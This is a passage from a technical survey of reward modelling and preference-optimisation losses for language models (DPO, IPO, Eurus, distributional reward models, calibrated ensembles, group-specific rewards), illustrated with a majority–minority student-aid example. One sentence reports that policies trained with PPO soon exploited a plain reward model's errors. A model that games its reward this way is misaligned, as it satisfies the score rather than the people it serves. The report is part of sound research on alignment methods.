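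A fixed margin treats a near-tie like a clear win. Meta's annotators for *Llama 2* (2023) also rated how much better the chosen response was, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". The reward model's loss can then use a margin $m(s)$ that increases with the strength rating $s$:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)-m(s)\big)$$

Meta considered accuracy on clearly different responses most important for its chat model. Its reward models were most accurate on "significantly better" pairs, although near-ties would be harder to rank under any loss. Strength ratings are expensive, and *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) instead sets the margin from the reward model's own confidence. This saves money, but the model's confidence doesn't measure how strongly the annotator preferred one response to the other.

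The Eurus loss came out of a failed experiment. Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, applied DPO to a 7-billion-parameter model and saw its average score on 12 tests, mostly of reasoning, fall from 46.5 to 44.5. KTO, a method that scores chosen and rejected responses separately, raised the average to 48.8. During DPO training the gap kept growing, but the rewards of both responses fell. In a 70-billion-parameter model they fell without limit and training failed. The researchers suspected that this does more harm in reasoning than in conversation, because a mathematics problem has far fewer correct answers than incorrect ones. For their reward model, they added two terms to the Bradley–Terry loss:

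$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)\big)-\log\sigma\big(-r(x,y^-)\big)$$

The Bradley–Terry term depends only on the difference between the two rewards. The extra terms also set their level by pushing the chosen response's reward above zero and the rejected response's below it. Removing the extra terms lowered accuracy on the reasoning part of the RewardBench benchmark from 87.0% to 77.5%, while removing the Bradley–Terry term lowered accuracy on difficult chat comparisons from 65.3% to 58.5%. Yuan, Cui and colleagues used the extra terms only for reasoning problems with known solutions. They see no problem with purely relative rewards for general human values, where many answers can be valid.

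### A finite gap

IPO addresses the opposite problem, a gap that grows too much. If everyone who judged a pair chose the same response, the DPO loss is minimised at an infinite gap, whatever the weight on the KL penalty. This is common because a pair with only one annotator always looks unanimous. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) attributes the problem to DPO's lack of a separate reward model, which provides regularisation in RLHF.

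IPO starts from the probability of winning a comparison:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[P(y\succ y')\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The opponent $y'$ comes from a fixed policy $\mu$, and $\tau$ is the weight on the KL penalty. As with DPO, the solution leads to a loss on preference pairs that needs no separate reward model:

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

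With unanimous labels and $\tau=0.1$, the difference between the log-ratios settles at 5. If the reference policy gave both responses equally often, the trained policy would give the rejected one 0.7% of the time. When a share $p$ of annotators prefer one response, the best-fitting difference is $(2p-1)/(2\tau)$. For the 80–20 split in the student-aid example, the difference is 3. The policy would still include the grant information 4.7% of the time, whereas DPO with the same KL weight would include it about one time in a million.

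IPO therefore reduces preference collapse, but it still favours the majority. According to *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), IPO's reward for a response is its average probability of beating responses from the reference policy. This reward lies between 0 and 1, so the gap stays finite. It is also a Borda count that gives more weight to opponents the reference policy produces more often. IPO thus explicitly optimises a Borda ranking, which Bradley–Terry training produces as a side effect. The result depends on which responses are compared here too, and *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) derives IPO's optimal policy as an explicit function of how the responses are sampled.

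IPO's finite target is also relative to the reference policy, so a model can reach zero IPO loss and still rank a pair the wrong way round, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows. Suppose the reference policy makes the rejected response $e^6$, or about 400, times as probable as the chosen one. If the target is 5, a model that meets it exactly still makes the rejected response about 2.7 times as probable. In Meng and colleagues' tests, IPO had a lower length-controlled win rate than DPO in all four settings, although a win rate based on a single judge would not show any benefit from keeping minority answers available.

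### How a growing gap can lower both probabilities

IPO limits how far the ratio between two responses' probabilities can move, but it doesn't keep either probability close to its original value, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out. Other losses that depend only on the gap have the same weakness. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) traces this weakness to "gradient entanglement".

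Let $g^+$ be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability with respect to the model's parameters, and $g^-$ the gradient for the rejected response. A DPO step on one pair changes the parameters by $C(g^+-g^-)$, where $C$ is a positive number. To a first approximation, the log-probabilities change by

$$\Delta\log\pi(y^+)\approx C\big(\|g^+\|^2-\langle g^+,g^-\rangle\big)$$

$$\Delta\log\pi(y^-)\approx C\big(\langle g^+,g^-\rangle-\|g^-\|^2\big)$$

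The inner product $\langle g^+,g^-\rangle$ is large when changes that make one response more probable also make the other more probable. Subtracting the second line from the first gives $C\|g^+-g^-\|^2$, which is never negative. The gap therefore grows or stays the same, but the chosen response does not necessarily become more probable.

Suppose the chosen response's gradient has length 1, the rejected response's has length 2, and their cosine similarity is 0.8, so their inner product is 1.6. The chosen response's log-probability changes by $(1-1.6)C=-0.6C$ and the rejected one's by $(1.6-4)C=-2.4C$. The gap grows by $1.8C$, but both responses become less probable, so probability moves to responses outside the pair. If the two lengths are swapped, both log-probabilities rise, which would be worrying if the rejected response were unsafe.

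Two responses that share many words have similar gradients. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short statements. When the two responses were single words, "Positive" and "Negative", DPO made the correct one more probable. When the same words followed both labels, DPO made the correct response less probable, and the drop was larger when the shared ending was longer. They explain this with a simplified model, in which a DPO step raises the probability of the correct label but lowers the probabilities of the identical words that follow it. Over a long ending, these losses can outweigh the gain.

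In larger models trained to summarise text, DPO also lowered the probabilities of both chosen and rejected summaries. SimPO and IPO lowered the average log-probabilities of both, so neither SimPO's fixed margin nor IPO's finite target prevented the problem. SLiC-HF made the chosen summaries more probable because its loss includes a separate term for them.

A drop in the chosen response's probability isn't always bad. In ordinary RLHF, both responses may be mediocre samples from a model still in training, and it is unclear whether either should become more or less likely. The concern applies when the model should learn to produce the chosen response, such as a correct proof, or when the rejected response must become rarer.

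### Separating the two updates

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, show that a training step for any of these losses moves the parameters in the direction $d^+g^+-d^-g^-$. The model and the data determine the two gradients. The loss determines only the weights $d^+$ and $d^-$, which DPO and IPO always set equal to each other. If $\rho$ is the cosine similarity between the gradients and is positive, the chosen response becomes no less probable and the rejected one no more probable when

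$$\rho\,\frac{\|g^-\|}{\|g^+\|}\;\le\;\frac{d^+}{d^-}\;\le\;\frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|g^-\|}{\|g^+\|}$$

Chen and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band. In the numerical example, it runs from 1.6 to 2.5, and DPO's ratio of 1 falls below it. Their method, reward calibration, rescales the two gradients during training to bring the ratio to the middle of the band, which is 2 here. The chosen response then becomes more probable and the rejected one less probable, although the gap grows only about half as fast. If the gradients are nearly parallel, the band almost disappears, so reweighting has to bring the ratio into a very narrow range.

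Another option is a loss with a separate term for each response. One such loss, DIL-BCE, has the same form as Eurus's two extra terms, with log-ratios in place of rewards. It stayed inside the band in a test on Mistral-7B. But DDRO, another loss of this kind, left the band when Chen and colleagues used it to train Pythia-2.8B.

On Mistral-7B, reward calibration raised the average score over six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning from 24.3 to 36.4 for DPO and from 16.5 to 36.3 for DDRO. Most of the other losses already scored about 36 without calibration, and calibration changed their averages by less than 0.4 points. The uncalibrated DPO and DDRO runs also had identical scores on three of the six benchmarks, which suggests that training had failed outright. On Qwen2.5-7B, the changes ranged from a loss of 0.05 points to a gain of 1.33. Calibration added less than half an hour to 11 hours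 of training on Mistral-7B, so it seems worth using to guard against failed runs, though it has little benefit for runs that are already going well.

None of those benchmarks measures whether different groups of users are satisfied. Calibration treats the label on each pair as correct and is designed to favour the chosen response without side effects.

### The student-aid example with a margin

The effect of a margin on a divided population is easiest to see with two responses. Let $g$ now be the reward for omitting the grant information minus the reward for including it. Each user's choice contributes a loss of $-\log\sigma(\text{gap}-m)$, where the gap is measured in the direction that the user chose. Since 80% chose omission and 20% chose the information, the total loss is

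$$-0.8\log\sigma(g-m)-0.2\log\sigma(-g-m)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$0.8\,\sigma(m-g)=0.2\,\sigma(m+g)$$

The left-hand side is the majority's pull on the gap, and the right-hand side is the minority's. They balance at $g=\ln 4\approx1.39$ with no margin and at about 2.15 with $m=1$. The gap grows because the margin mainly strengthens the pull of choices that the model already ranks correctly. At a gap of 1.39, adding the margin doubles the weight on each majority choice, from 0.20 to 0.40, but raises the weight on each minority choice only from 0.80 to 0.92.

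At $g=0$ the majority's pull is four times the minority's for every value of $m$, so no uniform margin can reverse the direction. With a 50–50 split the pulls are equal at $g=0$, and the gap stays at zero. The same calculation for the other losses gives these best-fitting gaps:

| Loss | 50–50 split | 80–20 split | Everyone agrees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley–Terry | 0 | 1.39 | No limit |
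| Fixed margin of 1 | 0 | 2.15 | No limit |
| Hinge with a margin of 1 | Anything from −1 to 1 | 1 | 1 or more |
| Eurus | 0 | 1.94 | No limit |
| IPO | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

For IPO, the gap is the difference in log-ratios multiplied by $\tau$. The hinge row leaves out SLiC-HF's extra term. A pure hinge gives the same gap of 1 whether the majority is 51% or 80%.

With a KL weight of 1 and a reference policy that favours neither response, a margin of 1 reduces the share of answers containing grant information from 20% to 10%. A uniform margin changes how strongly the policy favours the pooled preference, but it doesn't change whose preferences the policy reflects.

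Margins that depend on strength of preference are a partial exception. Suppose the high-income users rate their choice as barely better, for a margin of 0, and the low-income users rate theirs as much better, for a margin of 3. The gap in favour of omission shrinks from 1.39 to 1.12, and no margin for the minority, however large, could reduce it below 1.10. With a 60–40 split, the same margins would give the minority's response the higher reward. In general, non-negative margins can reverse a majority only if it is smaller than two thirds, because a margin can at most double the pull of a choice when the gap is zero. Such a method uses some information about how much people care, but it also gives more influence to annotators who call every preference strong.

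### Noise, disagreement and combining the methods

An 80–20 split can arise without two groups if everyone prefers the same response but a fifth of the labels are mistakes. Yeh and colleagues found an apparent mistake in the Anthropic data, where a user asked for date ideas other than board games. The labeller chose a response that just talked about board games over one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking together. If the minority labels are all mistakes of this kind, the margin is an improvement, because it halves how often the policy gives an answer that nobody wants.

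We cannot distinguish the two cases from pooled choices, but we could if we knew who made each choice. If the same people are in the minority on similar questions, they probably have different preferences, whereas mistakes should be spread across annotators. The disagreement in the re-annotation study by Yeh and colleagues seemed to come mostly from real differences between people, so noise is a poor default explanation, at least for everyday conversation. Noise is a much better explanation for disagreement about the mathematics problems used to train Eurus, where a solution is either correct or not.

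Experiments on margins rarely test this distinction. In SimPO's Instruct settings, one reward model scored five responses to each prompt and picked the best and worst, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the results. These experiments included no group of people whose preferences the margin could have overridden. The higher win rates are good evidence that a margin can help a model satisfy one consistent judge.

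Methods for diverse preferences usually still need a loss for preference pairs, and many apply a margin-based loss within each group. Group-robust DPO, for example, computes a DPO loss for each group and gives more weight to groups with higher loss. Splitting the data by group can make the choice of loss matter more. Low-income users all choose the grant information and high-income users all choose omission, so a separate Bradley–Terry model for each group would have no finite best-fitting gap. IPO would give each group a gap of 0.5 in the direction it prefers.

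A developer would still have to decide how to combine the groups. Averaging those two gaps by population gives $0.8\times0.5-0.2\times0.5=0.3$ in favour of omission, the same gap IPO learns from the pooled data. To reach a different answer, the developer must weight the groups differently, use another welfare rule, or give each group its own responses.

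## Predicting a distribution of rewards instead of one score

A reward model that gives each response one score learns the same reward gap whether annotators are unsure or firmly disagree with each other. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning (DPL) to tell these cases apart. A DPL reward model predicts a distribution of utilities for each response, which should cover the values that different people, or people using different criteria, would place on it. It learns from ordinary preference pairs and doesn't require records of who made each choice.

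### Two ways to predict a distribution

The mean-and-variance model replaces the single score with a mean $\mu(y)$ and a standard deviation $s(y)$, and assumes that utilities follow a normal distribution. (Both numbers also depend on the prompt, which the notation here leaves out.) The difference between two independent normal variables is also normal, so the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

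$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y_1)-\mu(y_2)}{\sqrt{s(y_1)^2+s(y_2)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. The loss for a preference pair is $-\log$ of this probability, with the chosen response as $y_1$. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that 92% of choices will favour the better response. If both standard deviations are 2, it predicts 64%.

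The categorical model instead assigns a probability $p_i(y)$ to each of $n$ possible utilities. Siththaranjan and colleagues used ten, evenly spaced from 0 to 1. The loss is

$$-\log\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}p_i(y^+)\,p_j(y^-)\,w_{ij}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is 1 if the chosen response's utility is higher, 0 if it is lower and ½ if the two are equal. This model can put half of its probability near 0 and half near 1, which a normal distribution cannot do. The loss uses only the order of the ten utilities, so their even spacing is a convention and not something the model learns.

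A single comparison cannot distinguish a small difference in means from a large variance. Comparing a response with both strong and weak opponents reveals its variance. For example, suppose a response has a mean of 0, and its weak and strong opponents have means of −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the response also has a standard deviation of 1, it beats the weak opponent 92% of the time and the strong one 8% of the time. If its standard deviation is 3, the figures are 74% and 26%. A Bradley–Terry model that matched 74% and 26% would predict that the strong opponent beats the weak one 89% of the time, but the true figure is 99.8%.

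Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested DPL on artificial responses numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone values a response below 0.8 at its number. From 0.8 upwards, half of people value a response at twice its number and the other half value it at zero, so the average utility still equals the number. A standard reward model ranks responses by Borda count, which falls from 90% just below 0.8 to 45% at 0.8. The DPL models correctly predicted high variance for the responses above 0.8.

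### What the width of the distribution means

A wide distribution means the model predicts that judgements of a response vary, not that it has seen too little data. More comparisons should make the estimated distribution more accurate, but it will stay wide if people really disagree. A model trained on little data can also predict a narrow distribution and be wrong. Measuring the uncertainty caused by limited data requires another method, such as training several reward models on different samples of the data and checking how much their predictions differ.

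DPL's estimates can also be wrong with unlimited data, because the loss treats the utilities of the two responses in a comparison as independent, even though the same person judges both. In the student-aid example, 20% of users value the grant information at 10 and the other 80% value omission at 1. A categorical model with these distributions predicts that omission wins 72% of comparisons. If people always pick what they value more, omission actually wins 80%, so the true distributions do not minimise the loss. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open the question of when DPL recovers the true distributions.

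To measure hidden context across a whole dataset, they adapt $r^2$ from regression:

$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)]+\mathbb{E}[s(y)^2]}$$

The numerator is the variance of the mean utilities across responses, and $\mathbb{E}[s(y)^2]$ is the average variance within a response. An $r^2$ of 1 means the text of a response fully determines its utility. An $r^2$ of 0.5 means hidden context accounts for as much variation as the text does. The variation within a response could come from differences in values, different readings of the instructions, or careless labelling, and $r^2$ doesn't distinguish between these sources.

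### Scoring responses by a low quantile

A developer can use the distribution to avoid responses that receive very low ratings in some judgements. Siththaranjan and colleagues score each response by its 0.01-quantile, the utility that 99% of the distribution exceeds. For a normal distribution this is $\mu(y)-2.33\,s(y)$. Suppose a safe response has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while a harmful but informative one has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The safe response then scores −0.2 and the harmful one −2.0, so the safe response ranks higher despite its lower mean.

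They tested this in 2023 on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of preference pairs. Annotators had chosen the more helpful response in one part and the less harmful response in the other, so in the combined data the criterion is hidden context. At first the reward models could infer the criterion from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to elicit bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the dataset by the opposite criterion. GPT-3.5 agreed with the human labels 63% of the time when it used the same criterion.

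They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B as a reward model in several ways. The $r^2$ values were clearly lower for the combined data:

| Training data | Mean-and-variance $r^2$ | Categorical $r^2$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpful | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmless | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The safety test used 187 pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful. The researchers counted how often each reward model gave the harmful response the higher score. They also measured helpfulness accuracy, the share of ordinary helpfulness comparisons in which the model agreed with the human label.

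| Training data | Reward model | Helpfulness accuracy | Prefers harmful response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpful | Standard | 72.6% | 52.4% |
| Harmless | Standard | 49.5% | 3.7% |
| Combined | Standard | 68.2% | 25.1% |
| Combined | Mean-and-variance | 68.4% | 30.5% |
| Combined | Mean-and-variance, risk-averse | 66.4% | 20.3% |
| Combined | Categorical | 66.2% | 32.1% |
| Combined | Categorical, risk-averse | 66.2% | 13.4% |

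Predicting a distribution made the reward model safer only when combined with risk aversion. When the researchers ranked responses by their means, both DPL models preferred the harmful response more often than the standard model did. Risk aversion reduced the categorical model's errors from 60 pairs to 25, compared with 47 for the standard model. With risk aversion, the mean-and-variance model made only nine fewer errors than the standard model. The categorical model's helpfulness accuracy was 2 percentage points below the standard model's with or without risk aversion.

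This is good evidence that DPL can detect two conflicting criteria and that a cautious score can use the conflict. But the test only scored reward models on existing responses, and nobody trained an assistant with these rewards. The researchers had also strengthened the hidden context by relabelling, so an ordinary dataset whose prompts reveal the criterion might benefit less. The hidden variable was also a labelling criterion, not the annotator's identity.

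When the hidden context is the annotator's identity, scoring responses by a low quantile can work against a minority. In the student-aid example, including the grant information has a mean utility of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, while omitting it has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Normal distributions with these figures have 0.01-quantiles of −7.3 for including the information and −0.1 for omitting it, even though nobody values the information below 0. Because a normal distribution is symmetric, the high utility of the information to low-income users widens the lower tail as well as the upper one. The true distributions both have a 0.01-quantile of 0, so the score would not separate the responses.

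### Fixing the scale with quality labels

The mean-and-variance model has another ambiguity, which its loss makes easy to see. Multiply every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number $c$:

$$\frac{c\,\mu(y_1)-c\,\mu(y_2)}{\sqrt{c^2s(y_1)^2+c^2s(y_2)^2}}=\frac{\mu(y_1)-\mu(y_2)}{\sqrt{s(y_1)^2+s(y_2)^2}}$$

The constant cancels, so every predicted probability and the loss stay the same. Adding a constant to every mean also leaves them unchanged. The Bradley–Terry model has only this second ambiguity, because it fixes the amount of randomness in people's choices.

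Rescaling rewards does not affect $r^2$ or how responses rank by a low quantile, so it cannot explain the HH-RLHF results. It matters when a developer compares standard deviations from two separately trained models, or when they train a policy, where doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the weight on the KL penalty.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, fix the scale with coarse labels on individual responses, such as bad, normal and good. The labels correspond to two thresholds $\tau_1<\tau_2$ on the utility scale. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the probabilities that a response's utility reaches each threshold, and let $z_k=\Phi^{-1}(q_k)$. Then

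$$s(y)=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad \mu(y)=\tau_1+s(y)\,z_1$$

With thresholds at −1 and 1, if 84% of judgements place a response above the lower threshold and 16% above the upper one, then $z_1=1$ and $z_2=-1$, which gives a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the figures for a second response are 69% and 31%, its mean is also 0 but its standard deviation is 2, so it is equally good on average but more divisive.

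The training loss adds a weighted cross-entropy loss on the three quality labels to the mean-and-variance loss on preference pairs. For each pair, Fang and colleagues use the proportion of annotators who chose each response, which keeps information that a majority label would discard. They prove that the errors in the estimated means and standard deviations shrink towards zero as data accumulate, at a rate that depends on the smaller of the two datasets. A large set of preference pairs therefore cannot make up for very few quality labels. The guaranteed rate is slow when the reward model uses many features. With ten features and functions of moderate smoothness (a smoothness index of 2), halving the error takes about 128 times as much data.

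Fang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on MultiPref, a dataset with several human judgements per pair. The quality labels came from the existing reward model Skywork or from DeepSeek language models, not from people. Accuracy on RewardBench was 71.7% for Bradley–Terry and 73.2% for the mean-and-variance model. Adding quality labels raised it to between 78.4% and 82.1%, depending on their source. On PPE Preference, a benchmark of human choices, the version with labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58.2%, below Bradley–Terry's 59.3%. After training on the larger HelpSteer3 dataset, the versions with quality labels scored between 61.4% and 63.0% on the same benchmark, above Bradley–Terry's 60.9%.

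Fang and colleagues also trained policies with PPO and scored the results with a separate, stronger reward model. Policies trained on the plain mean-and-variance model soon began to exploit its errors, while those trained on the version with quality labels stayed stable. When the researchers used the reward models to pick the best of several responses, they got better ones by scoring with lower quantiles.

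Two things could explain these gains. The labels fix the scale, but they also pass on judgements from a capable external model, which the Bradley–Terry and plain mean-and-variance models did not receive. Giving every method the same labels would separate the two effects. It is also unclear what the variance now measures. Each response receives one label from one automated judge, so the labels contain no direct information about how people differ. They may instead teach the model how hard the judge's score is to predict. Having several people label each response would match the theory more closely but cost more.

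### Several peaks of opinion

Fixing the scale still leaves a distribution with a single peak. If half the raters give a response 0 out of 4 and half give it 4, a normal distribution with the right mean and variance peaks at 2, a rating that nobody gave. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) avoid choosing the distribution's shape in advance by generating rewards with a diffusion model, the kind of model that generates images by gradually removing random noise.

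Training starts with a known reward $r_0$, which may be a list of ratings for attributes such as helpfulness and correctness. The procedure mixes it with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$r_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;r_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step $t$ increases, so later steps contain more noise. A small network learns to predict the noise from the noisy reward, the step number and a fixed language model's representation of the prompt and response. To score a new response, the network starts from pure noise and removes it over ten steps, which gives one sampled reward. Repeating this 32 times gives an approximate distribution, which can have any number of peaks.

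A second version trains on preference pairs, which contain no ratings. Wang and colleagues therefore assign the chosen response a target of 0.5 and the rejected one −0.5, and add a Bradley–Terry loss. Only the version trained on ratings has been tested directly against human opinion.

That test used HelpSteer2, in which several people rated each response from 0 to 4. For helpfulness, the ratings differed by at least 2 points on 43% of responses, and 28% of responses had separated clusters of ratings. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that opinion has several peaks. But Halpern and colleagues count only 3.5 annotators per comparison on average in this dataset, and with so few ratings, clusters appear easily by chance. If three people each drew a rating from a single-peaked distribution that gives the ratings 0 to 4 probabilities of 5%, 20%, 50%, 20% and 5%, their ratings would differ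 by at least 2 points 42% of the time. In 24% of cases, at least one rating between the lowest and highest would be unused. The published percentages could therefore come from a population with hardly any separate camps.

Wang and colleagues then used three measures of the distance between the model's distribution and the human ratings of each response, where lower is better. Wasserstein distance measures how far, on average, ratings would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. The other two compare the probability of each rating and ignore how far apart the ratings are. The baseline in the table below predicts the dataset's overall distribution of ratings for every response.

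| Attribute | Prediction | Wasserstein | Jensen–Shannon | $L_1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | Diffusion model | 0.804 | 0.215 | 0.907 |
| Helpfulness | Same distribution for every response | 1.030 | 0.231 | 1.012 |
| Correctness | Diffusion model | 0.846 | 0.251 | 1.006 |
| Correctness | Same distribution for every response | 1.019 | 0.224 | 0.994 |

The diffusion model was closer to the human ratings of helpfulness on every measure. For correctness, it was closer only by Wasserstein distance. It had learned something about which responses get which ratings, but its typical error was still about 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Part of that error must come from having so few human ratings. The comparison also lacks the most relevant baseline, a mean-and-variance or categorical model that makes a separate prediction for each response, so the experiment cannot show whether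 allowing several peaks helped.

The peaks in the model's predicted distributions match human disagreement only loosely. The model predicted several peaks in helpfulness for 63.2% of responses that received both low and high ratings, but also for 37.6% of responses whose ratings differed by at most 1 point. One possible reason is a default setting that multiplies the influence of the text on each denoising step by 7. A value of 1 would sample from the distribution the network learned, but Wang and colleagues chose 7 because it ranked responses best on a benchmark.

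The diffusion model scores responses reasonably well. It averaged 66.2 on six benchmark scores, compared with 64.3 for the reward model whose fixed language model it reuses, but took 1.6 times as long to run. Subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the mean, a much milder form of risk aversion than using the 0.01-quantile, improved the choice of the best response by less than 0.4 points in every test. Declining to judge the most uncertain cases helped more. On one set of helpfulness comparisons, removing the most uncertain 30% raised accuracy from 80.8% to 88.1%.

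### Matching the share of people who prefer each response

A developer who trains a policy on the mean of a distribution has gone back to one score for everybody. Halpern and colleagues keep the disagreement by training an ensemble of $k$ reward functions $r_1,\dots,r_k$, with weights $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_k$ that add up to 1. Each reward function ranks the responses in its own way, and the ensemble's prediction for a pair is the total weight of the functions that prefer $y_1$:

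$$\hat p(y_1\succ y_2)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j\,\mathbf 1\big[r_j(y_1)>r_j(y_2)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if $\hat p$ matches the share of people who prefer $y_1$, and the calibration error is the average squared difference between the two. In the student-aid example, an ensemble is perfectly calibrated if it has one reward function that ranks omission first, with weight 0.8, and one that ranks the grant information first, with weight 0.2. A Bradley–Terry model can also predict the 80% share correctly, but its single ranking always puts omission first.

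A developer can then train a separate policy on each reward function. The developer could show users answers from all the policies, let each user pick one, or choose a policy at random for each request in proportion to its weight. With random choice, about 20% of answers would include the grant information, even if each policy always gave its highest-scoring answer.

The ensemble can be small. If $k$ people drawn at random supply the reward functions, the expected calibration error is at most $1/(4k)$, regardless of the population's size. So 25 functions are enough for an error of 0.01, which corresponds to a typical mistake of 10 percentage points. However, Halpern and colleagues prove that unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated ensemble in general, even for one prompt with exactly known preferences.

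They therefore build the ensemble one reward function at a time. The first learns to predict the proportion of annotators who chose each response. Each later function learns to predict what the existing ensemble still gets wrong, and then they adjust all the weights. Each pair needs labels from several annotators, and even then the observed proportions are noisy. With four annotators and an evenly divided population, even a perfectly calibrated ensemble would still have a measured error of 0.0625.

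Halpern and colleagues trained ensembles of eight Llama-3-8B reward models on each of four datasets, three with human annotators and one with simulated ones. They compared the ensembles with an ideal single reward function that always sides with the majority. That function's error is 0.04 on a pair where annotators split 80–20 and 0.16 where they split 60–40. On new prompts in all four datasets, ensembles of just two to four reward models had lower errors than the single function, and the benefit levelled off at about six. The reward models also ranked responses differently from one another. The researchers did not fine-tune a policy on each reward, so they did not test whether the resulting assistants would differ in useful ways.

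Calibration could also preserve views that developers would not want a model to act on. Halpern and colleagues define an outlier as a reward function that disagrees with the population much more often than the best single function does, and prove that removing outliers adds only a limited calibration error. But the guarantee is loose. If the calibration error is 0.01 and the developer wants to discard at most 10% of the weight, a function counts as an outlier only if it disagrees with people more than 120% of the time, which is impossible. Halpern and colleagues also accept that a neutral answer or a refusal may be better than any mixture of opinions on highly contested questions.

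The reward functions may not correspond to real people or groups, because different mixtures of preferences can produce the same split of choices on every pair of responses. A perfectly calibrated ensemble may therefore contain no reward function that ranks half the population's favourite response first. To learn the rewards of actual groups, a developer needs to know which choices came from the same people, or collect full rankings instead of pairwise choices.

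## Learning a separate reward for each group

The simplest way to learn a separate reward for each group is to divide the preference pairs by group and fit a reward model to each part. This requires a group label for each person and enough comparisons from each group. Without labels, a developer has to infer the groups from people's choices.

### Known groups and small samples

Separate reward models make poor use of limited data. Suppose each group's reward is linear, so that $r_u(x,y)=\langle\phi(x,y),\theta_u\rangle$. Here $\phi$ is a list of $d$ features that a language model computes from the text, and $\theta_u$ contains group $u$'s weight on each feature. The error in estimating $\theta_u$ shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{d/N_u}$, where $N_u$ is the number of comparisons from that group. A group that supplies 1% of the data therefore has an error bound about ten times as large as it would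 have if it supplied all the data.

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, reduce this problem by assuming that groups have some traits in common, such as a preference for correct answers. They write

$$\theta_u=B\,w_u$$

where $B$ is a matrix with $d$ rows and $K$ columns, one for each trait, and $w_u$ contains the group's weights on the traits, which add up to 1. Everyone's comparisons help to estimate $B$. With 1,000 features and 5 traits, a small group's own comparisons have to determine only 4 free numbers instead of 1,000.

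Mukherjee and colleagues state a guarantee in which every group's error shrinks as the whole dataset grows. This can't be right in general, because a group with no comparisons would get the same guarantee even though the data can't determine its weights $w_u$. The proof treats the errors of all the groups as a single vector. More realistically, the error in $B$ should shrink as the whole dataset grows, while the error in $w_u$ should still depend on the group's own comparisons.

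The experiments compare SharedRep-RLHF with MaxMin-RLHF, the method of Chakraborty and colleagues, which fits a separate reward model to each group. Both methods then train one policy with the max-min objective. In one test, GPT-2 wrote film reviews for a simulated majority that wanted brevity and a minority that mostly wanted positive reviews but also cared about brevity. In the other, a small Qwen model solved school mathematics problems. Both groups gave correctness a weight of 20%, but the majority otherwise wanted short answers and the minority wanted elaborate, Socratic ones. These are the minority's average scores:

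| Minority's share of data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics. On reviews, SharedRep-RLHF came closer to this score than MaxMin-RLHF at every minority share, but on mathematics it did so only when the minority share was 10% or less. Its advantage on mathematics may disappear above that because a larger minority has enough data of its own, so sharing mainly exposes it to the majority's taste for short answers. Chance differences between training runs probably matter too, since MaxMin-RLHF did better on mathematics with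 a 1% minority than with a 5% or 10% one, which sample size cannot explain.

The theory doesn't explain the gains, either. Both tests had two groups, and Mukherjee and colleagues used 2 traits for reviews and 16 for mathematics. When the linear model has at least as many traits as groups, each group can have its own column of $B$, so the best-fitting rewards are the same as those of separate models. The gains may instead come from training a shared layer on both groups' comparisons. A test with many groups and few traits would show whether sharing works for the reason given.

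### Sorting people with expectation-maximisation

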